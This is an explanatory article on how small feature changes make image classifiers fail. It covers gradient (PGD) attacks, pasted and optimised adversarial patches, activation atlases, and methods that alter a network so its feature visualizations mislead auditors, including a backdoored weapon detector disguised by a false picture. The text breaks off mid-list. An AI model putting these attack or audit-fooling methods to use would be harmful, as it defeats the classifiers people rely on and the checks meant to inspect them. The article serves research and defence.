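# How small changes to learned features make image-recognition systems fail

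## What a vision model learns and what it means to alter a feature

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, correctly labels a photograph of a grey whale, but pasting a small picture of a baseball into the photograph changes the network's top answer to "great white shark". Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, traced the error to a detector in the network that responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth.

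An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. The classifiers here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on large sets of labelled pictures determines the constants in this arithmetic, called weights. During training, the network learns to compute intermediate quantities that help tell the classes apart. These quantities represent properties of the image, such as fur, wheels or red stitching, which researchers call features. The baseball case is one of many in which a small, well-chosen change to the features turns a correct answer into an absurd one.

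### From pixels to a label

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet and listed the size of every stage, so we can easily follow one picture through the network. The picture enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer slides 64 filters across this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values in a 7-by-7 window by its weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting number is a unit's activation, which is large where the window contains the pattern that the filter matches.

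Each later layer does the same to the activations of the layer before it. A layer about halfway up has 512 units and applies each of them at every position in a 14 by 14 grid, so it encodes the picture as 196 lists of 512 numbers. Each list is called an activation vector, and either a single vector or the whole grid can be called the layer's representation of the image. Units at different depths detect different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) documented units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and a unit in a much later layer that responds to dog heads in any pose. In the layers between, Carter and colleagues found features for eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share.

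At the top, the network averages its last grid of activations into a single vector $h$ of 1,024 numbers and computes from it a raw score, or logit, for each of 1,000 classes. Leaving aside a constant, the logit of class $c$ is a dot product, $z_c = w_c \cdot h$: multiply each activation by the weight that belongs to it for that class, and add. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

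$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the exponential magnifies those differences, so a fairly small one can produce a confident answer. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 5 gives it more than 99%.

### Features as directions

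Single units match some features well, such as curves, but match others badly. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no visible property. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already questioned whether single units are special, because the images that most excited them seemed, by eye, no more coherent than the images that most excited random combinations of units. That conclusion went too far. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a later finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random combinations do, though a single unit is still only one of many candidates for a feature.

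The usual remedy is to treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, that is, as a particular mixture of units. On this view, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the image activates it. Take an invented layer of three units and three features: grey skin, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0); water, (0, 0, 1); and red stitching, (0.8, −0.6, 0). A whale photograph activates skin at 5, water at 3 and stitching at 0, so that

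$$h = 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3\,(0, 0, 1) + 0\,(0.8, -0.6, 0) = (3, 4, 3)$$

Pasting in a baseball that activates stitching at 2 changes the vector to (4.6, 2.8, 3). One unit has risen and another has fallen, but neither alone shows that stitching has appeared. The dot product of $h$ with the stitching direction does, because it rises from 0 to 2.

Suppose the whale logit has weights of 1 for skin and 0.5 for water, while the shark logit has weights of 0.8 for skin, 0.5 for water and 1.5 for stitching. Stitching counts toward shark because it activates the same direction as teeth. On the original picture, whale leads shark by 6.5 to 5.5, which gives whale a 73% probability if these are the only classes. Adding the baseball leaves the whale logit at 6.5 but raises the shark logit to 8.5, so the network now predicts shark with 88% probability.

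Real layers hold many more features than this, usually more than they have units, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. This one used 32,000 directions in a 768-dimensional space. With just eight directions active for each image patch, it accounted for over 88% of the variation in the activations.

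Treating a feature as a direction is a good working approximation for vision models, but probably not the final account. Fel and colleagues also found that the directions cluster more than the hypothesis predicts, and they suggest that a concept may be a bounded region around typical examples (a rabbit among animals, brown among colours) rather than an endless direction. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adds that an accurate decomposition need not be one that people can understand; the standard quality scores for sparse autoencoders on images did not agree with one another or with a score meant to approximate human judgement. In support of the hypothesis, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which pushing activations along such a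 direction changes the model's output, so the network must be using the direction in its computation. Most of the paper's examples, however, come from language and board-game models.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and attackers

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that barely visible changes to an image could make every network they tried misclassify it, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a fast one-step method for making them, which changed GoogLeNet's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

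An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed and a person would still label it correctly. The change added to the original image $x$ is called the perturbation, $\delta$. To keep it small, researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and accept only images $x + \delta$ for which the size of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The two most common measures of size are the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

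The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm can rank the same two changes in opposite order. An 8-bit image stores each value in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting all 150,528 values of a GoogLeNet input by one step gives a maximum norm of about 0.004 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.5. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 makes both norms equal 1. Neither norm measures what a person notices. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the maximum norm in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and named fuller measures of perceptual similarity as a task for later research.

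An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. In one targeted attack, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the image classifier AlexNet label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, but *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that universal perturbations mislead a model on many inputs at once.

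Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute with them. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of over a hundred methods, divides black-box attacks into three types. Score-based attacks use the model's numerical scores, decision-based attacks use only the final label, and transfer-based attacks use another model. An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was made on, so the attacker can develop it on a substitute network and then use it on the target.

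The 2013 experiments also measured transfer. Adversarial images of handwritten digits made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a separate network with two layers of 100. Larger random noise caused no errors. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with images made for the smaller network causing an error rate of only 6.6% in the larger one. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that transfer attacks are still not guaranteed to succeed on the target.

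### Searching with the gradient

A perturbation's direction matters more than its size. When Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed for that network, about a sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to zero. An attacker can compute an effective direction from the network's weights.

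The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's loss. The loss, which training lowers by adjusting the network's weights, is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

1. Start from the original image $x$, or from a random point within the budget around it.
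2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value, using backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses for the weights.
3. Move each pixel value by a small fixed step $\alpha$, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, or that has left the valid range of pixel values.
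5. Repeat from step 2, typically for some dozens of rounds, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

For the maximum norm, one round is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label and $\Pi$ the pulling back. If a pixel value starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step is 0.01, four upward steps would bring it to 0.54, and the projection holds it at 0.53. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss, hence a climb.) For a targeted attack, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out, the attacker puts the chosen wrong label in place of $y$ and steps down the loss instead of up. The method that Goodfellow and colleagues published is the one-step version, with $\alpha = \varepsilon$.

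Using only the sign of the slope, and ignoring its size, suits the maximum norm. Close to the original image, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope at pixel value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to that value. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the loss rises most when every pixel value changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $g_i$. The total increase is then about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which can be large even though each term is tiny, because there are 150,528 terms.

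PGD does not prove that the perturbation it finds is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and reached nearly the same loss every time. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients does much better, though they grant that rare, worse points may exist. Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried within a budget, so a better attack can lower it but never raise it. It also depends on the attacker's access. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks on small colour photographs kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against transferred attacks.

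### Three ways to alter a learned feature

**A visible object in the picture.** The baseball raised $a_i$ for stitching because it added real stitching to the image. Researchers call an attack feature-level when it changes something a person can see and describe, such as an object or a texture. In one kind, the copy/paste attack, one natural image is inserted into another to cause an unrelated misclassification. The attacker doesn't need to control individual pixels, and norm budgets are of little use because a pasted patch replaces some pixel values entirely. Researchers must instead judge the image's true class, which can be difficult. When Carter and colleagues enlarged the baseball, the network's top answer changed again, to "baseball", which is hard to call a mistake.

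PGD and similar attacks shift many pixels slightly, which changes the representation from $h(x)$ to $h(x + \delta)$. This change can have a large component along the stitching direction even though the picture shows no stitching. The attacker must control the image file and also needs the model's weights, a substitute network, or many queries to the model.

**A change inside the network.** A researcher can alter a feature without changing the picture, by adding a multiple of $v_i$ to the activations while the network is running or by setting a unit's output to zero. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which covers models that combine images with text, describes this as the practical appeal of the linear view, since ordinary linear algebra is enough to steer concepts if they are directions. Because the input doesn't change, the result is not strictly an adversarial example. It is closer to a controlled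 experiment, since it changes one feature and holds the rest of the representation fixed, which editing the picture can't guarantee.

Changing the weights affects every image the network processes afterwards. In the three-unit example, suppose someone lowers the shark logit's weight on stitching from 1.5 to 0. The network again classifies the whale with the baseball as a whale, with a whale logit of 6.5 and a shark logit of 5.5. But the same direction also carried evidence of teeth, so the shark logit no longer receives that evidence from photographs of sharks with open mouths.

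## Using pictures of a model's features to make it fail

Carter and colleagues discovered the baseball's effect by computing pictures of the features inside InceptionV1. They noticed something like a baseball among the features that favour "great white shark", and predicted that a real baseball pasted into a photograph would mislead the network.

### Computing a picture of a feature

A feature visualization is an image computed to activate a chosen unit or direction. Like PGD, the procedure adjusts the pixels step by step, but it starts from random noise and raises the unit's activation instead of the loss. For a direction $v$, it raises the dot product $h \cdot v$. There is no perturbation budget because there is no original photograph to stay close to.

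This simple form of the method works badly. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), the image fills with noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't occur in photographs, and these patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples. Researchers therefore constrain the search. They can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses the noise but also weakens genuine edges. They can shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. Or they can search only among images that a separately trained generator can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

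An alternative is to search a dataset for the photographs that excite the unit most, but photographs contain many things at once. Optimization helps separate what drives the unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it, but it usually gives a single extreme example. In *Feature Visualization*, one unit's picture suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Adding a term that rewarded differences between several pictures of the same unit produced some without eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur texture. Photographs that excited the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

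### Building the atlas

A picture of each unit would still give a poor overview, because the network normally uses units in combination. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter and colleagues, collected combinations that occur in practice by running a million randomly chosen training images through InceptionV1 and recording one activation vector per image, from a random position away from the edges.

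The UMAP algorithm then placed the million vectors on a flat map, keeping similar vectors close together where possible. The researchers drew a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and computed one picture for each average. In the atlas of a middle layer, one region shows animal heads and fur, followed by legs, bare ground, and then beaches and open water. Text, people and fruit have separate regions.

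For these pictures Carter and colleagues changed the usual objective. Instead of $h \cdot v$ alone, they maximized

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}}$$

which is the dot product multiplied by the $n$-th power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose one image gives a dot product of 10 with a cosine of 0.5, and another gives 8 with a cosine of 0.9. The plain objective prefers the first image. With $n = 1$ the scores become 5 and 7.2, so the second image wins because its activations point more nearly in the intended direction.

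The atlas contains only activations that the sampled images produced. Its flat layout distorts distances between 512-dimensional vectors, and averaging the activations in a cell can hide a rare but important feature. The layout also changes with the settings of the mapping algorithm and the size of the grid.

### From a picture to a predicted error

A picture of a feature doesn't reveal which answer the feature favours. Carter and colleagues estimated this with attribution, a measure of how much an activation contributes to a logit, which they took from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). For the activation vector $h_{x,y}$ at position $(x,y)$ and the logit $z_c$ of class $c$, the attribution is

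$$A_c(x,y) = h_{x,y} \cdot \nabla_{h_{x,y}} z_c$$

The gradient measures how fast the logit rises as each unit's activation rises. Multiplying each rate by the unit's activation and adding up the products for all units at one position estimates how far the logit would fall if those activations dropped to zero.

The estimate is exact in the last layer before the logits. There, InceptionV1 averages a 7 by 7 grid of vectors and takes the dot product of the average with the class weights $w_c$, so each position contributes $w_c \cdot h_{x,y} / 49$, and these contributions add up to the logit (again leaving aside a constant). In earlier layers, the formula uses a straight-line approximation of everything between the activation and the logit, which can be far off. Suppose a later unit outputs $\max(0, a - 4)$, where $a$ is the activation. At $a = 5$, the output and the slope are both 1, so the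 attribution is 5, although removing the activation would lower the output by only 1. At $a = 3$, the slope and the attribution are both zero, but a pasted object that raised $a$ to 6 would raise the output to 2.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) gives a real example of such a failure. For a correctly classified photograph of a fireboat, the gradients highlighted irrelevant pixels below a bridge, because the prediction function had flattened near that image and its gradient was tiny. The atlas avoids one cause of flattening by using logits, since the softmax flattens as a probability approaches 1. It also averages the attributions in each cell, which reduces noise but cannot remove an error they all share.

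Using attributions, Carter and colleagues could display only the activations that support a given class. For "fireboat", the pictures from a middle layer showed windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly, and the water helped to tell the two classes apart. Classes commonly share features in the middle of the network, where a few hundred units must serve a thousand classes. To look for exploitable cases, the researchers compared two similar classes at a time, arranging the pictures from left to right by the difference between each picture's attributions to the two classes. Then they looked for a picture far to one side that didn't seem to belong there.

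### Three pasted objects

In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", a round, shiny, metallic feature appeared on the scuba side. It also had a strong attribution toward "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize a diver's air tanks. Adding a patch that resembled the locomotive feature to a photograph of a snorkeller changed the network's answer to "scuba diver".

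The grey whale followed the same pattern. The baseball-like feature was on the shark side, but its attributions pointed to many kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". This explains why a small baseball produced "great white shark" and a large one produced "baseball". Suppose, for illustration, that the logits before the patch are 9 for whale, 8 for shark and 2 for baseball, and that each grid position the ball covers subtracts 0.2 from whale, adds 0.5 to shark and adds 1.5 to baseball. With two positions covered, the logits are 8.6, 9 and 5, so shark wins. With ten covered, they are 7, 13 and 17, so baseball wins. The shared detector always adds more to baseball than to shark, but shark starts so close to whale that a small ball is enough to put it first.

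The third patch, an inset of noodles in a photograph of a frying pan, moved the network's answer toward "wok" but lowered the original classification less than the first two patches did. Noodle-like features also had more similar attributions to the two classes, which put them nearer the middle of that comparison. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. If so, this is a different kind of weakness, because noodles really are weak evidence of a wok in the training photographs and the network need not confuse them with anything else.

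The researchers call the locomotive and baseball detectors "multi-use" features, because each responds to very different things that look alike. Each could also be described as detecting a single visual property, such as red marks beside white, that appears in two classes. Other units, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, are harder to describe this way. An attacker can exploit either kind of detector by using an object from one class as evidence for another.

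### How often the patches worked

Single photographs prove little, since a researcher can keep trying until one works. Carter and colleagues therefore tested ten patches for each of the three cases, including the original one, on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the model's answer to the intended class for about 2 in 5 images. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the best patch size for each image, the rate rose to about 1 in 2.

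If the patch had an independent 40% chance of success at each corner, it would succeed in at least one of the four corners in 87% of images, even without a choice of size. The actual rate of about 50% implies that the patch tends to fail on the same images wherever it is placed. Success therefore seems to depend more on the photograph, and presumably on how close it already is to the intended class, than on the patch's position.

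A patch also covers part of the picture. Since the two classes in each pair are similar, hiding some of the whale might be enough to make the model choose shark, whatever the patch shows. To check for this, Carter and colleagues compared every patch with a patch of random noise. That is the right control for the effect of hiding part of the picture, but it doesn't test whether other natural objects for which the atlas predicted no effect would have worked as well.

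The figures come from one network, five years old when the work appeared, and from pairs of classes that the researchers picked by hand. They note that many comparisons yield no usable patch and that some features in the pictures have no effect when pasted in. The test images also came from the same training set as the atlas, so the results don't establish a success rate on new photographs. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that optimized adversarial patches work far more reliably. Later work such as *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries* (2021) also studied copy/paste attacks. The hand-made patches are interesting because people predicted them from an understanding of the network.

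### Similar predictions on other networks

Later researchers made such predictions for other networks, using words instead of pictures to describe the detectors. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) studied a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. For each unit just before the output, the method searched for the logical combination of labelled concepts, such as "water or river, and not blue", that best matched where the unit was active. The weights from the unit to each class then showed which classes the unit supported.

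One unit that supported "swimming hole" detected water that wasn't blue. Recolouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the four networks tested. Another unit supported "clean room" but also detected ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed ResNet-18's answer to "clean room", but this did not happen across the other networks. An error that several networks share probably comes from their common training data, while an error in one network may come from how it combined its features.

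In the same work, 31% of a random sample of 128 units were active for at least some unrelated concepts. However, the formulas described the units only loosely. With up to ten concepts allowed per formula, the average overlap between formula and unit was only 0.099, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some units that appear mixed may therefore detect a single property that the dataset doesn't label.

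Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated the prediction for a newer kind of network. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and classifies an image by finding the class name whose vector is closest. They studied a vision transformer version, which divides the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. They traced each unit's effect on the final image vector, approximated that effect by one direction, and described the direction as a sum of a few word or caption vectors. The words for one unit included both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

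To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, the researchers selected the 100 units that most affected the choice between the two and collected the words associated with those units, leaving out synonyms for deer. A language model wrote captions that combined a dog with some of these words, and an image generator drew the scenes. The researchers then removed by hand any image that contained a deer or lacked a dog. On average, 22.7 out of 100 images fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when they used randomly chosen units.

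That was the best of five class pairs. In the other four, between 5.3 and 8 images out of 100 misled CLIP, compared with at most 1.3 for random units. For birds mistaken for frogs, choosing words whose vectors resembled the difference between the two classes gave 5, which is too close to the method's 8 to tell them apart given the variation between runs. These rates also can't be compared directly with the atlas's 2 in 5, because Gandelsman and colleagues generated whole new scenes and CLIP had to choose between only two classes. Still, the experiment extends to a modern architecture the central finding that knowing what else a unit responds to helps to predict which images will mislead the network.

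### Altering a network to produce false pictures

The atlas method depends on pictures that are somewhat related to how the network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who controls the network can remove this relation almost completely. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs, while feature visualization of the same unit produces a picture of a doughnut.

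The circuit starts from a feather unit $F$, a doughnut unit $D$, and a new classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant $k$, one can write its output as

$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E))$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualization, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Each step then makes the image look more like a doughnut. The classifier's task is easy because feature visualization starts from noise and never produces anything resembling a photograph. The classifier was right for 99.49% of test images. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualizations of the entire last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

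The researchers' second method doesn't need a classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs produce and dominate at higher levels. In a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the model's accuracy.

An inspector could find added parts like these by examining the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, left the structure alone and retrained the existing weights. Feature visualization starts near a predictable point, so the attacker only needs to reshape the unit's activation along a "tunnel" from there to a target image $q^t$. Inside the tunnel, the retrained unit should approximate

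$$\phi(q) = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert q^t - q \rVert^2 + C$$

where $q$ is the current image (in whatever coordinates the search uses) and $\gamma$ sets the steepness. The gradient, $\gamma(q^t - q)$, always points at the target. With step size $\epsilon$, each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ is 0.1, less than 1% of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second term in the training penalizes any change to the network's activations on ordinary images.

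Small networks reproduced the target image almost perfectly. In a ResNet-50, the picture for "wolf spider" took on the eyes and fur pattern of the Dalmatian in the target photograph and the green of its tennis ball, but not the photograph's layout. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images as well as before. So an attacker can replace the picture with little loss of accuracy, but can't make it match just any image in a large network.

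Bareeva and colleagues also simulated an audit. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP with every assault rifle mislabelled as harmless, then altered the network so that the picture of its rifle feature resembled a penguin. The detector still classified every rifle as harmless and recognized 98% of other weapons. An auditor who relied on the picture would have attributed the harmless classification to a penguin feature and missed the fault.

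As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the photographs that activate the feature most. The manipulation is meant to preserve behaviour on photographs, so these should stay much the same. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 images were the same before and after, and none showed a penguin. For the spider feature, about 72 were the same, although a Dalmatian now ranked first. They also cite earlier work in which retraining changed the top photographs as well, so this defence cannot catch every attacker.

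Attribution offers another check, but only against some attacks. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes a manipulation called ProxPulse, which alters feature visualizations but hardly changes the ranking of connections by attribution. A second method, CircuitBreaker, demonstrated in AlexNet, changes both. An attacker can also change the input instead of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes ways to transform a gradient-based attribution map with a tiny perturbation while the prediction stays almost the same. In networks built from linear pieces, the output is continuous where two pieces meet, but its slope, which these maps depend on, can jump. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends such attacks to models that combine images and text.

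### Pictures from networks that nobody altered

Carter and colleagues studied an unaltered InceptionV1, so a different result from Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant to the atlas. Geirhos and colleagues fed feature visualizations of the output classes back into an unaltered InceptionV1. If a visualization for "cat" captures how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do.

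Researchers compared the activations that visualizations and photographs produced in each layer. They scaled similarity so that 1 was typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 was typical of two photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a cat visualization resembled cat photographs about as little as it resembled photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. Similarity rose only in the last third.

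This is good evidence that a visualization can reach a high class score by an unusual route through the network. It is weaker evidence against the atlas, on which Geirhos and colleagues did not run the check. They started from output classes and maximized the score without using any photographs. An atlas picture starts from an average of activations that photographs produced, and its objective favours matching the direction of that average over producing a strong activation. The picture may still render the average poorly. Newer methods, such as *VITAL* (2025), also try to make pictures more understandable by aligning them with a distribution, and the same check can show whether their pictures follow the same route as photographs.

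Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no method based only on a unit's extremes can guarantee accurate predictions of its other activations for neural networks in general. Suppose a unit's lowest activation is 0, its highest is 10, and we know which images produce them. Guessing 5 for a new image is never wrong by more than 5. No rule guarantees a smaller error, because many networks share the same two extremes and differ everywhere in between. It is also impossible to guarantee a correct prediction of whether the new activation is closer to 0 or to 10. These limits hold even if the activation is known to be a convex function of the inputs, or to always rise with them.

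The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that one can't assume pictures of trained networks don't mislead, but not that they usually do. In practice, though, the activations between a unit's extremes matter. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that descriptions based on a unit's highest activations are incomplete, and extend them to lower activation ranges.

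Photographs can also be misread, especially with vision transformers. These networks mix information across the whole image, so the patch where a feature is most active may not be what activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature that seemed to detect open mouths but required eyes and a nose together, as in a roaring face. They confirmed their explanations by inserting the patches they thought activated the feature and measuring its response.

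### Testing the prediction on real images

Pasting in a photograph of a baseball partly answers the objection to feature visualizations, because the computed picture isn't used in the final measurement. The picture only supplies a guess about what will count as evidence for a shark, and if the guess is wrong, the paste should fail. In the altered network with the feather unit, someone who trusted the doughnut picture would predict that a doughnut in a photograph raises the feather score. The unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs, so the test would show that the picture is false. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats its learned features as sources of hypotheses to test.

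A changed label shows that the object has the predicted effect, but not that the detector in the feature picture causes it. The baseball could also raise the model's score for shark through its curved outline or its contrast with the water. Measuring the detector's activation before and after pasting in the ball would help narrow down the cause, and suppressing the detector while the ball is in the photo would directly test whether the effect depends on it.

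Such tests also cannot find an error unless a picture leads someone to look for it. An auditor of the altered weapon detector who saw a picture of a penguin might paste penguins into photographs of weapons, find little effect, and have no reason to try an assault rifle.

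## Objects and printed words that mislead image recognition

Carter and colleagues found the baseball by studying pictures of features. An attacker who doesn't need a natural object can instead compute the pasted image directly, with the same kind of gradient search that PGD uses. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a printable sticker this way in *Adversarial Patch*. The network VGG16 classified their photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

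### A patch for any scene

PGD fits a perturbation to one photograph. Brown and colleagues wanted a single patch that would work in photographs they had never seen, so they maximized its average effect over many scenes:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here $A$ applies a random rotation and rescaling $t$ to the patch $p$, then pastes it into a photograph $x$ at a random location $l$. The target class is $\hat y$. The pixels in the patch can take any values.

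Maximising the average log-probability favours patches that work in every scene. Suppose one patch gives the target a probability of 0.9 in half the scenes and 0.01 in the rest, while another gives it 0.3 in every scene. The first has the higher average probability, 0.455 against 0.3, but the lower average log-probability, −2.36 against −1.20, so the search selects the second.

Brown and colleagues attacked five networks trained on ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs that also supplied InceptionV1's thousand classes. They made some patches for a single network and one for all five. To test transfer, they also trained a patch on four networks and tried it on the fifth. All of these worked far better than a photograph of a real toaster pasted in at the same size. A patch designed to look like a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign kept much of its effect. Transfer was weaker outside the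 laboratory, where a printed patch misled a commercial phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

The researchers suggest that the patch works because networks are trained with one label per picture. A photograph may show several objects, but only one counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous one. This explanation is plausible for a network such as InceptionV1, which averages the contributions from 49 grid positions and sets no fixed ceiling on any of them. If a banana adds 2 to its logit at each of 20 positions, the average is about 0.8, while a patch that adds 30 to the toaster logit at each of only 5 positions produces an average of about 3.1.

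If this explanation is right, a system that labels each object separately should label the patch a toaster and still detect the banana. Brown and colleagues expected this result but did not test it.

### Searching for a feature that people can describe

The toaster sticker shows that a network is easy to mislead, but it reveals little about what the network has learned. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used Brown and colleagues' method to make a classifier mistake bees for flies. The resulting patch was full of fine patterns but contained no coherent object, so they searched for changes to the hidden layers of an image generator instead of changes to the pixels.

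Their generator, BigGAN, turns a list of random numbers into a photograph-like picture. Changing a pixel alters only that pixel, but changing the activations in one of the generator's hidden layers alters shapes, colours and textures. The researchers inserted the resulting picture into many photographs as a square patch covering at most 1/16 of the area. (They also tried altering part of a generated scene, and cutting the altered part out as an irregular patch, with a limit of 1/8. Square patches generally worked best.) The search looks for the change $\delta$ to the generator's activations that minimizes

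$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

The classifier under attack is $C$, and $A$ now produces the photograph with the generated patch in it. The first term, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that $C$ gives to the target class. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing Brown and colleagues' objective. The second term controls what the patch looks like:

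$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1 V + \lambda_2 R + \lambda_3 H - \lambda_4 Q$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set the weight of each part. The search takes the patch out of the photograph, resizes it, and computes $R$, $H$ and $Q$ from the patch alone.

- $V$, the total variation, is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, like the one in feature visualization.
- $R$ is the loss of BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. It is low when the discriminator classifies the patch as real, so this term favours realism.
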